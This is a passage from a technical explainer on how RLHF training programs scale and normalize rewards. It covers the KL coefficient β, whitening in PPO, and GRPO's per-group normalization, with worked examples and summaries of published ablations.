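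Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the training time a policy needs to raise its average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts, so it is 10 times larger if V is 1,000 times smaller. It applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small, and keeps it from growing quickly, for any policy that chooses tokens through a softmax, as language models do. It assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and it does not guarantee that high variance makes training fast. Multiplying all rewards by c multiplies V by c², but Razin and colleagues warn that this may not solve the problem, because noise may dominate a gradient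 estimated from samples when the true gradient is very small, and scaling amplifies this noise. In their preliminary experiments, scaling the rewards did not change the trends they had found. They think more sophisticated scaling could still help, especially with more answers per prompt, and they suggest training reward models to put wider margins between answers.

### Normalizing before or after subtracting the KL cost

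Dividing rewards by a standard deviation before subtracting the KL penalty changes the effective β, because the division scales only the reward. If the division comes after the subtraction, it scales both terms by the same factor and their balance stays the same.

For example, suppose an answer has a score of 3 and a log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of 10, with a β of 0.1 and a divisor of 2. The KL penalty is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Subtracting the penalty before dividing gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Dividing only the score, then subtracting the penalty, gives 3/2 − 1 = 0.5. Subtracting before dividing would give the same result with β = 0.2, since (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5, so dividing the score alone by 2 doubles the effective β.

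The rule holds only if the divisor is the same for every answer, since a divisor that varies by prompt also changes how much each prompt counts. Division keeps the balance between reward and KL penalty only if the number being divided already includes the penalty, regardless of how late in the program the division happens. Whitening PPO's advantages therefore keeps the balance, while dividing GRPO's advantages changes it because they don't include the penalty.

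When Meta trained Llama 2, it normalized the reward score before subtracting the KL penalty. It used one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, chose one of their scores for each answer, and inverted the sigmoid that had squeezed that score into the range from 0 to 1. It then whitened the result and subtracted β times the KL divergence. According to the paper, whitening increases stability and balances the score properly with the KL penalty. It also gives β a meaning that does not depend on the scale of either reward model. At β = 0.01, which Meta used for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, a rise of one standard deviation in the score offsets 100 nats of divergence. At β = 0.005, used for the models with 34 and 70 billion parameters, it offsets 200 nats.

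Whitening with the current batch's statistics makes the effective β equal to β · σ, where σ is the current standard deviation of the raw scores. The policy's answers may become more alike during training, which lowers σ. If σ falls from 2 to 1, the effective β halves, although the configured β stays the same. Computing the mean and standard deviation once, on the reference policy's answers, keeps the effective β constant. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their scores on the reference policy for a related reason, to keep the reward's scale consistent throughout training.

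### Published values of β

A published β is useful to other developers only if they also know the score's scale. The table lists three sources that give both. The fourth column shows 1/β, the amount of KL divergence that a one-standard-deviation rise in the score offsets. The last column gives the result of the normal-distribution formula with a standard deviation of 1.

| Source | Score scale | β | KL offset by one standard deviation (nats) | KL at the optimum by the formula (nats) |
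|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | Mean 0, variance 1 on the reference policy | 0.1 | 10 | 50 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Same | 0.03 | 33 | 556 |
| *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* | Mean and standard deviation measured on the initial policy | 0.02 | 50 | 1,250 |
| Same | Same | 0.01 | 100 | 5,000 |
| *Llama 2*, 7 and 13 billion weights | Whitened | 0.01 | 100 | 5,000 |
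| *Llama 2*, 34 and 70 billion weights | Whitened | 0.005 | 200 | 20,000 |

The last column is not realistic. Ziegler and colleagues limited summaries to 75 tokens, so 556 nats would require an average of more than 7 nats per token. The formula gives such large values because a normal distribution always contains a better answer, however rare, while a real set of answers has a best one. The large values still indicate that with β this small, the length of training probably affects how far the policy moves more than the penalty does. Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models for 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

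In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a known reward function for positive sentiment, which let them measure how far a trained policy was from the optimum. They estimated the best reward available at each level of KL divergence by sampling many texts from the reference policy and reweighting them by e^(r/β). After training on 2 million texts, the policy was still well below the estimated best reward for its KL divergence, and further training closed most of the gap. For a short run, it is therefore safer to copy the ratio s/β from a similar recipe of similar length than to calculate β from the formula.

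Some published values of β are harder to apply to other reward models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* shifted its reward model's scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* did the same with human demonstrations. This fixes the mean but not the spread, so the second paper's usual β of 0.02 is a poor guide to the right β for a different reward model. In *REBEL*, the program subtracts 0.05 times the log-ratio from the reward model's score, and that coefficient is a poor guide for the same reason. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, tried a wide range of coefficients and compared the results by human ratings. Coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

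### Adjusting β during training

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β. At each update t the controller computed

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β(t+1) = β(t) · (1 + 0.1 · e)

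β rises when the measured divergence is above the target, which pulls the policy back toward the reference model, and falls when the divergence is below it. For texts of 24 tokens, the targets were 6 nats on a task that rewarded vivid description and 10 nats on one that rewarded positive sentiment. By the normal-distribution formula, these targets correspond to β values of 0.29 and 0.22 at the optimum if the spread is 1. A policy that has not yet reached the optimum needs a lower β to reach the same divergence.

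The controller can change β by at most 2% per update, so if a developer triples the scores, β takes at least 56 updates to triple and restore the old balance. Until then, the penalty is too weak. Afterward, the run returns to about the same KL as before, so the change in scale is visible in the logged values of β but not in the final KL.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* used a manual version of the same idea, choosing β ad hoc to reach a KL range considered reasonable. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* still implements the automatic version, but most programs now use a small fixed β, such as the 0.05 that Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, cites from the open-instruct training library. He also notes that the developers of the language model GLM-5 dropped the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". When Lambert's own team tested a small penalty while training agents to work in a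 computer terminal, it made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and the team settled on β = 0.

Another option is to lower β during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared this with the reference resets described in the previous section. Researchers first proposed resets to stop the KL penalty from dominating the reward. If that is why resets work, a weaker penalty should work equally well.

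The experiments used Reddit summaries, with a larger reward model standing in for human judgement. For a policy with a billion weights, the researchers tried fixed β values from 0.03 to 0.08 without resets, and from 0.2 to 0.4 with a reset every 200 steps. They also tried a schedule that kept the original reference policy and used β/i in round i, which has the same optimum in each round as the resets. The schedule clearly beat a fixed β but did not match the resets. The researchers attribute this to resets keeping the policy close to the good answers it found in the previous round, whereas a schedule only weakens the pull towards the original starting point.

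*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) had earlier reported a similar result. Lowering β improved PPO's results but did not match a method that moved the reference policy and also retrained the reward model. The comparison doesn't show how much each of those two changes contributed. The two papers also share a first author, so they are not fully independent evidence.

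The advantage of resets also varied between tasks and models. On the Reddit summaries, resets raised the share of summaries that beat the reference from 62.2% to 78.1% for the one-billion-weight policy, and they helped two of the other three policies. The fourth, a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, scored 82.0% with resets and 82.5% with a fixed β. On a set of general instructions, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, resets did slightly better for the smallest of three models (17.4% against 16.9%), but a fixed β did better for the two larger ones (27.6% against 27.1%, and 52.8% against 49.2%).

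## Centering and whitening inside PPO

PPO subtracts the critic's prediction from the rewards, so an offset in the reward model's scores should not matter once the critic has learned it. Many PPO programs still center or rescale up to three quantities: the score of the whole answer, the reward of each token, and the advantage of each token. The code for these steps looks alike, but their effects differ. Normalizing the score changes the effective β, as the previous section showed. Whitening the advantages mainly changes the size of the updates. Whitening the token rewards can change how long the policy's answers become.

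### Centering the score

A reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary offset, which can vary a lot from one training run to the next. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) reproduced OpenAI's early summarization work with open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. For the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model, the average validation score was 0.9, with a standard deviation of 2.4 across seeds. Within a seed, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.4, which varied by only 0.2 across seeds.

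The simplest remedy subtracts one constant from every score, as in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* computes the mean score of the reference summaries and builds the correction into the reward model's final layer as a bias. A critic copied from that reward model then starts with the same offset.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes this kind of normalization as a way to get a reward with lower variance. Subtracting one constant from every score leaves the variance of the scores unchanged, but it can change the variance of the gradient estimate. In the three-answer example, A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores 0, 1 and 2. If the policy is a softmax over one adjustable weight per answer, the factor ∇ log π(y|x) for C's weight is 0.8 when the sampled answer is C and −0.2 otherwise. The update from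 one sample is this factor times the score.

| Scores of A, B, C | Update from A | Update from B | Update from C | Average update | Standard deviation | Samples until noise equals signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0 | −0.20 | 1.60 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 7 |
| 100, 101, 102 | −20 | −20.2 | 81.6 | 0.26 | 40.7 | 24,500 |
| −0.7, 0.3, 1.3 | 0.14 | −0.06 | 1.04 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 2 |

All three versions raise C's weight by the same amount on average. With an offset of 100, though, a developer would have to average about 24,500 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the signal.

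*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) gives the same reason for standardizing scores: a shift keeps the order of the answers but can make the gradients unstable. Its procedure subtracts the mean of the current batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. (The printed formula for the standard deviation squares each score before subtracting the mean, which is presumably a misprint.)

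Changing the rewards for checkable answers from 0/1 to −1/+1 doubles them and shifts them down by 1. The doubling widens the gap between right and wrong from 1 to 2, which halves the effective β. The shift matters when the program subtracts no baseline. With 0/1 rewards, a wrong answer then produces no update. If the policy is right 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight answers contain no right answer, so the policy learns nothing from them. With −1/+1 rewards, the update from each wrong answer lowers that answer's probability and raises the probability of the other answers, including other wrong ones.

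The table below gives the noise (the standard deviation of the update from one sample) divided by the average update, for a policy that chooses between one right and one wrong answer.

| Chance of the right answer | 0/1 rewards | −1/+1 rewards | Either, after subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

The −1/+1 rewards are less noisy than the 0/1 rewards while the policy is right less than 75% of the time, and noisier above that. Subtracting the average reward makes the two codings equivalent, but it doesn't always give the least noise. When the policy is right 90% of the time, a right answer earns only 0.1 on the 0/1 scale after the subtraction. Most samples then barely change the policy, and the rare wrong answers supply nine-tenths of the average update through a few large updates. These ratios will differ for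 a policy with many possible right and wrong answers. Subtracting the average mainly protects against a large offset shared by all rewards.

PPO's critic removes that offset once it has learned it. Until then, the offset can distort the updates even if the program whitens the advantages. According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a line-by-line account of OpenAI's 2019 code, the critic's output layer started at zero, so its first predictions were all 0. Suppose every score is 5 points too high and answers have 50 tokens. Generalized advantage estimation, with the usual factor of 0.95, then adds 5 points to the last token's advantage, 4.75 to the one before it and 0.4 to the first. Whitening subtracts the average addition of 1.85, which leaves +3.15 on the last token and −1.45 on the first, however good the answer was. For a while, the policy learns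 to repeat the way it ends answers and to avoid the way it begins them. OpenAI's 2019 code avoided this problem because it had already normalized the scores to a mean of 0.

Centering rewards over a whole dataset does not center them for each prompt, which matters when training also assigns a fixed score to some outputs. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* gives −1 to any summary that lacks an end marker, to teach the policy to finish. For one Reddit post in the paper, the largest reward model scored the human reference −1.7 and the starting policy's summary −3.4, so an unfinished summary at −1 would have received a higher reward than either.

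### Subtracting the score of a baseline answer

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, center each prompt separately. Before reinforcement learning starts, the reference policy writes k answers to every training prompt and the reward model scores them. During PPO, the program subtracts the mean of those k scores from the score of each new answer:

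contrastive reward = r(x,y) − mean of r(x, baseline answers)

The baseline answers are fixed in advance, so the subtracted number depends only on the prompt and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Subtracting it can still help training, because the critic no longer has to learn each prompt's offset. More baseline answers give a steadier estimate of that offset. If the scores of answers to a prompt have variance s², the difference between a new answer's score and one baseline score has variance 2s². Averaging five baseline scores reduces this to 1.2s².

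According to the paper, contrastive rewards also reduce the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable, but raw scores already do this to the same extent. In the paper's analysis, scores are 0 or 1, and the reward model wrongly gives a bad answer 1 with probability c₀ and a good answer 0 with probability c₁. The expected contrastive reward contains the factor 1 − c₀ − c₁, which shrinks as errors become more common. Raw scores average 1 − c₁ for a good answer and c₀ for a bad one, so the gap between them is also 1 − c₀ − c₁. With error rates of 10% and 20%, the gap is 0.7 before and after the subtraction.

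The method has another component that does change the effective β. Shen and colleagues found that subtracting the baseline made the rewards smaller, which they compare to lowering the learning rate. They therefore multiply the contrastive reward by

λ = running mean of the raw scores / running mean of the contrastive rewards

The KL penalty is not multiplied by λ, so the effective β is β/λ. If the raw scores average 6 and the contrastive rewards average 1.5, λ is 4 and the penalty has a quarter of its configured strength. λ also changes during training. At the start, the policy is the same model that wrote the baseline answers, so the contrastive rewards average about 0, and λ can be very large or negative.

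The experiments trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models. GPT-4 compared the answers, and human annotators decided ties and cases where its judgement was inconsistent. With five baseline answers, the method's win rate against ordinary PPO exceeded its loss rate by 17.7 percentage points on harmlessness prompts, 18.5 on helpfulness prompts and 28.0 on summaries. Each set had about 100 prompts, so the standard error of these margins is 7 to 9 points. On helpfulness, the margin rose from 2.9 points with one baseline answer to 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five. On harmlessness, it showed no clear trend, at 15.7, 11.7 and 17.7 points respectively.

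The size of the gain depended on which of two public reward models acted as judge. UltraRM ranked the new method's responses above PPO's 54.4% of the time on dialogue prompts and 51.8% on safety prompts. For PairRM, the figures were 77.2% and 76.3%. The evidence favours the method as a whole, but a comparison at matched KL is needed to separate the effect of the subtraction from that of the weaker KL penalty that λ can cause.

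### Three operations with similar names

Score normalization subtracts a mean μ₀ from each answer's single score and divides by a standard deviation σ₀ before adding any KL penalty. Hugging Face reports that OpenAI's 2019 code stored this step as a gain and a bias. For a target mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, the gain is 1/σ₀ and the bias is −μ₀/σ₀, so scores with mean 4 and standard deviation 2.5 get a gain of 0.4 and a bias of −1.6. The code computed both constants once before and once after training the reward model.

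Token-reward whitening works on all the token rewards in a minibatch together. Each token's reward already includes its KL penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. The program computes the mean m and standard deviation s of these rewards, subtracts m from each, divides by s and adds m back.

Advantage whitening, the last step before clipping in the first section's PPO example, normalizes all the token advantages in a minibatch together and doesn't add the mean back.

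| Operation | Formula | Computed over | KL cost already inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score normalization | (R − μ₀)/σ₀ | One score per answer, usually from the starting policy | No |
| Token-reward whitening | (r_t − m)/s + m | All token rewards in the minibatch | Yes |
| Advantage whitening | (A_t − mean)/standard deviation | All token advantages in the minibatch | Yes |

*Don't throw away your value model!* (2023), which reuses PPO's critic to guide text generation after training, describes two of these variants. Score normalization usually keeps its constants fixed throughout PPO, while token-reward whitening recomputes them for every batch. A developer can convert the critic's predictions back to the reward model's units when the constants are fixed, but no single conversion works when they change from batch to batch.

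Reward whitening and advantage whitening often use the same function, with a setting called shift_mean. With shift_mean=False, the function adds the mean back, and with shift_mean=True it leaves the mean at 0. Hugging Face's post describes the setting the other way round. OpenAI's 2019 code whitened rewards with shift_mean=False and advantages with shift_mean=True. Version 0.8.3 of TRL, Hugging Face's training library, has the same function with a mask that leaves out padding, the filler tokens after a short answer.

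### Whether the first two operations are redundant

There is a plausible argument that a program that whitens its advantages needs neither token-reward whitening nor score normalization.

Token-reward whitening turns every token reward r_t into w·r_t + b, where w = 1/s and b = m(1 − 1/s). The return from token t is the sum of the remaining rewards, so it becomes w times the old return plus b times the number of remaining tokens. If the critic adapts by multiplying its predictions by w and adding b times the expected number of remaining tokens, the added terms cancel and every advantage is w times its old value. Advantage whitening then divides w out. The critic's squared error is multiplied by w², but changing the coefficient of the critic's loss corrects for that.

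A similar argument applies to score normalization. Dividing both the score and β by σ₀ divides every token reward by σ₀. Subtracting μ₀/σ₀ then changes only the last token's reward, by a constant that the critic can learn.

The argument about score normalization holds if the constants stay fixed, the critic has had time to adapt, and the developer changes β. If β stays the same, normalization strengthens or weakens the penalty, as the previous section explained. The program must also rescale any fixed limits or scores.

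When answers vary in length, the critic cannot fully cancel the constant b that whitening adds to every token's reward. The critic can predict how many tokens remain on average, but the policy decides when to stop. If the policy writes 50 tokens more than the critic expected, the answer receives an extra 50b of reward that the critic's earlier predictions did not include. The constant acts as a bonus or penalty for length, which changes the reward gaps between answers and therefore the optimal policy.

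Potential-based shaping leads to the same conclusion. Adding b to every token's reward is equivalent to shaping with a potential that grows by b with each token. Shaping preserves the optimal policy only if the potential is 0 at the end of the answer, but here it is b times the answer's length.

### What whitening charges for length

The next calculation uses only the whitening formula and an invented example, and no published experiment has measured these numbers. Suppose a batch contains many 50-token answers with no KL cost and a score of 3. Each answer has 49 token rewards of 0 and one of 3. The mean is m = 3/50 = 0.06, and the standard deviation is s = √(9/50 − 0.06²) = 0.42. The constant that whitening adds to every token is

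m(1 − 1/s) = 0.06 × (1 − 2.381) = −0.083

The first 49 tokens now each have a reward of −0.083, and the last has 3/0.42 − 0.083 = 7.06. The total is still 3 because the code adds the mean back.

Suppose one answer in this large batch has 100 tokens and also scores 3. Its total is 3/0.42 − 100 × 0.083 = −1.14, which is 4.14 less than the total for a 50-token answer with the same score. Because whitening multiplied the score by 1/0.42, this difference equals 4.14 × 0.42 = 1.74 points on the reward model's scale. The longer answer would need a score of 4.74 to match the shorter one's total. For comparison, the standard deviations of the scores from Huang and colleagues' reward models ranged from 1.4 to 1.9.

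The formula matches Hugging Face's printed output for whitening nine rewards from 1.2 to 2.0, which have a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.0667. For the smallest reward, the formula gives 1.2/0.258 + 1.6 × (1 − 1/0.258) ≈ 0.05, and the printed value is 0.0508.

Whitening can penalize or reward length, depending on the scores. In this example, adding 50 tokens changes an answer's reward by (s − 1) times the typical score.

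| Typical score on the last of 50 tokens | m | s | Constant per token | Value of 50 more tokens, in points of the original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.06 | 0.42 | +0.083 | +1.74 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.42 | −0.083 | −1.74 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.40 | +0.057 | +4.00 |

If scores start below 0 and rise above it during training, token-reward whitening first rewards the policy for longer answers and then penalizes it for them. If a developer multiplies the scores by 3.3, so that a typical score goes from 3 to 10, the penalty becomes a reward. Advantage whitening would cancel this multiplier if the developer also multiplied β by 3.3, but token-reward whitening would not, because it divides the deviations from the mean by s and then adds back the undivided mean.

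The per-token deduction can be large compared with the KL penalty. With a score of 3, it is 0.035 points on the original scale, which equals the KL penalty for 0.7 nats of divergence per token at β = 0.05.

Not adding the mean back makes the length penalty larger in this example. The formula (r_t − m)/s subtracts 0.06 points per token on the original scale, so 50 extra tokens lower the total by 3 points, which is the whole score. Dividing by s alone has no effect on length, because a reward of 0 stays 0. Developers can therefore control the scale of the token rewards by dividing by s, without subtracting the mean or adding it back.

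The effect also disappears if every answer has the same number of rewarded tokens. This was true of OpenAI's 2019 code on its style tasks, where, according to Hugging Face, the policy always generated 24 tokens, even after an end marker. Every answer received 24 copies of the constant, so the critic could learn the total and the redundancy argument held. The same function can affect length if a developer reuses it in a program where answers stop at different points.

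### What advantage whitening does

Advantage whitening also shifts every token's advantage by a constant, but this doesn't create a length penalty. A token's reward counts towards the return of every earlier token, including the one where the policy chose to continue, whereas its advantage multiplies only its own ∇ log π. Given the text so far, ∇ log π averages 0 over the tokens the policy might choose next, so subtracting a constant from the advantages leaves the average gradient unchanged, whatever the length.

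Estimating the mean from the same batch introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the batch grows. PPO's clipping introduces another bias, because the clipping limit depends on the sign of the advantage. In the three-token example from the first section, the advantages were 0.62, 0.60 and 0.40. If the batch mean were 0.5, whitening would make the third advantage negative. PPO would then lower that token's probability and stop at a limit below its old value, instead of raising it and stopping at a limit above. The limit affects only the later gradient steps on a batch.

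Dividing advantages by their standard deviation matters most late in training. As the policy approaches its optimum, the true advantages shrink towards 0, leaving mostly error in the critic's predictions. If the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the division multiplies advantages by 20 instead of 2. The updates therefore don't shrink as the policy converges, and Adam doesn't shrink them either, because it also adjusts for gradient size. Lowering the learning rate does, and OpenAI's 2019 code lowered it to 0 over the course of training.

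Advantage whitening also makes plain gradient updates insensitive to the reward's overall scale. Lambert recommends whitening rewards or advantages for stability and describes the effect as stronger than that of mapping scores to the range 0 to 1. But the length calculation shows that whitening rewards is not interchangeable with whitening advantages.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes the advantage whitening in TRL's PPO as important, but says there is no obvious counterpart for its own method, which trains the policy and the critic with one combined objective. It suggests that finding one might bring significant improvements.

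### What the ablations found

Two published ablations cover centering and whitening inside PPO. An ablation removes or changes one component of a program to measure its effect. Both studies used PPO recipes from 2023 and 2024 to train language models with about 7 billion weights or fewer.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Chinese prompts, 20,000 about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. Their plain PPO runs eventually collapsed. The reward score kept rising while human and GPT-4 judgements did not improve, answers became longer, and the policy moved far from its starting point. They tested three ways of handling the scores.

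Dividing the rewards by the standard deviation of a rolling sum made little difference, and the runs still collapsed in the same way. Shen and colleagues later reported that dividing by a running standard deviation slowed their training considerably. The standard deviation kept rising, so the rewards kept shrinking. With β fixed, shrinking rewards also make the KL penalty relatively stronger. The papers share two authors, so the results aren't fully independent.

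Normalizing the scores and clipping them to a narrow range, from −δ to δ, kept training stable for longer. At δ = 0.3, one of the settings used, 76% of normally distributed scores would be clipped, so the policy learns little more than whether an answer was above or below average. Even so, the training metrics kept climbing, and Zheng and colleagues expected a collapse if training continued. Wider ranges led to higher scores late in training, but not to better human judgements.

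Normalizing and clipping the advantages had a similar effect, though the right clipping range was harder to find. The paper recommends constraining the rewards instead and advises against combining several of these operations. In its tests, changes to the advantages conflicted with changes to the critic's loss.

A KL penalty did more for stability than any of these steps. The paper contrasts the runs above with later ones that added a penalty of 0.05, which suggests that the earlier runs had none. A change in effective β therefore probably doesn't explain the benefit of clipping. Clipping more likely helped by limiting extreme scores, because collapsed policies in these experiments produced a long tail of unusual scores. The paper's recommended recipe, PPO-max, normalizes and clips the scores using their past mean and variance before adding the KL penalty.

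*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* tested token-reward whitening in an ablation. It trained policies of all three sizes on Reddit summaries with β = 0.05, with and without whitening, and used GPT-3.5 to compare the results with human-written summaries. With whitening, the summaries were shorter, and GPT-3.5 preferred them to the human-written ones less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well.

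This result fits the length calculation. In one example from the paper, the score on the last token was 4.5, and summaries could have at most 53 tokens. Ignoring KL penalties, the per-token rewards of a 53-token summary with that score have mean m = 0.085 and standard deviation s = 0.61, so whitening would penalize length. Either GPT-3.5 preferred longer summaries or longer summaries were better, so a policy that learned to write shorter ones would lose more comparisons.

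The experiment doesn't prove that mechanism. The whitening function printed in the paper has no mask. If the program added the constant to the padding after a summary's end too, the total added would be the same for short and long summaries. Slower training could also explain the result, since PPO's summaries were generally longer than the starting policy's, and a policy that has moved less would write shorter ones. Two of the runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and produced unreadable strings of joined words, so averages at that size may reflect collapse more than whitening.

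### Finding out what a library does

Lambert warns that open-source RLHF tools differ widely in such details. Defaults can also change between versions, so the installed copy of TRL, OpenRLHF or verl may not use the setting a paper reports. A developer can check by running the tool's reward-processing code on made-up numbers.

Three tests can show how a PPO program processes rewards. The first uses β = 0 and a batch of answers of different lengths. Before any whitening, every token reward except the last should be exactly 0. If these rewards have another constant value after processing, the program is whitening token rewards and will reward or penalize longer answers. The second test adds 5 to every score. If the last token's processed reward stays the same, the program subtracts a batch mean. If it rises by more than 0 but less than 5, the program probably divides the scores by a fixed standard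 deviation. The third test doubles the scores. If the processed rewards don't change, the program divides by a standard deviation from the current batch, and a fixed β will not adjust to changes in the spread of the scores.

With β back at its usual value, doubling the scores, β and the critic's predictions should leave the whitened advantages unchanged. If the advantages double, the program does not whiten them, and the learning rate has to change whenever the reward's scale does.

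## Normalizing rewards within each prompt

PPO's whitening uses one mean and one standard deviation for a whole batch of prompts. GRPO computes both within each prompt's group of G answers, so answer i, with score r_i, has the advantage

A_i = (r_i − μ)/σ

Here μ is the mean of the G scores and σ is their standard deviation. Subtracting μ only removes an offset, but dividing by σ changes the objective, and researchers disagree about whether that change helps.

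### Subtracting the group mean

RLOO compares each answer with the average score of the other G − 1 answers, b_i. The scores in the group add up to r_i + (G−1)·b_i, so the group mean is that sum divided by G, and

r_i − μ = (G−1)/G · (r_i − b_i)

If four answers to a prompt score 0, 1, 1 and 2, the answer that scored 2 gets an advantage of 1.33 under RLOO, which subtracts the average of the other three scores (0.67). Subtracting the mean of all four scores gives it 1.00, three quarters as much.

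Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, note that the learning rate can absorb the constant factor (G−1)/G. This works if the loss has no other terms, but GRPO has a separate KL term that the factor does not shrink. Centering alone therefore raises the effective β to β·G/(G−1), an increase of 14% at G = 8 and under 2% at G = 64. RLOO avoids this by subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before centering.

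### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

The division makes the advantages independent of the reward model's units. Scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2 and scores of 100, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.2 both become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Multiplying every score by 2.5 therefore leaves the training run unchanged. But the division also gives advantages of the same size to a prompt whose answers differ greatly in quality and a prompt whose answers are almost equally good.

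In a group of G answers, no advantage can exceed √(G−1) in size, and an answer reaches this limit when all the others tie. For example, in a group of eight, an answer that scores higher than seven tied answers gets an advantage of 2.65, whether the margin is 0.01 or 100.

With rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the update has a simple form. Suppose k of the G answers are right. Then μ = k/G and σ = √(k(G−k))/G. Each right answer has the advantage (1 − k/G)/σ, and each wrong one has −(k/G)/σ. Write s₊ for the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the right answers and s₋ for its average over the wrong ones. The group's average update is

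(1/G) · [k · (1 − k/G)/σ · s₊ − (G−k) · (k/G)/σ · s₋] = k(G−k)/(G²σ) · (s₊ − s₋) = σ · (s₊ − s₋)

The last step uses k(G−k)/G² = σ². Bay and Yearick call this result the group-standard-deviation identity. Moving along s₊ − s₋ makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, and σ sets the size of the step. Without dividing by σ, the result is σ² · (s₊ − s₋). Liu and colleagues proposed that version in 2025 as Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which also changes how GRPO averages over answer length.

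| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Step size with division (σ) | Step size without (σ²) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 3.0 |

Evenly split groups still produce the largest step, but dividing by σ reduces the gap between them and other groups. A group whose answers all get the same score has σ = 0 and produces no reward update. Some methods, such as DAPO, discard these groups and sample replacements.

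### The objective that the division creates

Let p be the policy's chance of answering a prompt correctly. As the group grows, k/G approaches p and σ approaches √(p(1−p)). Without the division, the update approaches p(1−p) · (s₊ − s₋), which is exactly the gradient of p. The policy therefore learns to maximize the average of p over all prompts. With the division, the update approaches

∇p / √(p(1−p))

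For large groups, GRPO maximizes the average of 2·arcsin√p, because the derivative of 2·arcsin√p is 1/√(p(1−p)). Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues and add the exact formula for finite groups.

Both functions rise with p, so if there is no KL penalty and the policy can learn each prompt separately, maximizing either one gives a policy that answers everything correctly. They can rank updates differently when prompts compete for the same weights. Suppose one update would raise a hard prompt from 5% to 10%, and another would raise a medium prompt from 50% to 57%. The second update increases the average of p more, since it gains 7 points instead of 5, but the first increases the arcsine objective more, by 0.19 instead of 0.14.

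GRPO weights a small improvement in p by the slope 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5, 3.3 at p = 0.1 and 4.6 at p = 0.05. The slope is also 4.6 at p = 0.95, so almost solved prompts get as much weight as very hard ones. Liu and colleagues describe this as a difficulty bias, and their method gives every prompt the same weight.

Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the shift with Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, each with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved it in 64 attempts. In the large-group limit, problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% contribute 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. The share from problems with success rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%.

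Small groups weaken the effect, because eight answers to a very hard prompt are often all wrong. At G = 8, a hard prompt with p = 0.05 receives 54% of its large-group update, and a medium prompt with p = 0.5 receives 93%. The hard prompt's weight is 2.5 and the medium prompt's is 1.9, compared with 4.6 and 2 in large groups. Reaching 95% of the large-group update takes 11 answers for the medium prompt and 69 for the hard one. The group size therefore helps determine which objective GRPO optimizes.

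Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-parameter policy, at G = 8. The extreme prompts' share of the update was 14.3% without dividing by σ and 17.0% with it. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start had an average success rate of 0.88 without the division and 0.99 with it. Part of that gap may come from larger steps, because σ never exceeds 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update. The policies shared no weights, so the simulation could not show what happens when updates for different prompts conflict.

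### The effect on the KL penalty

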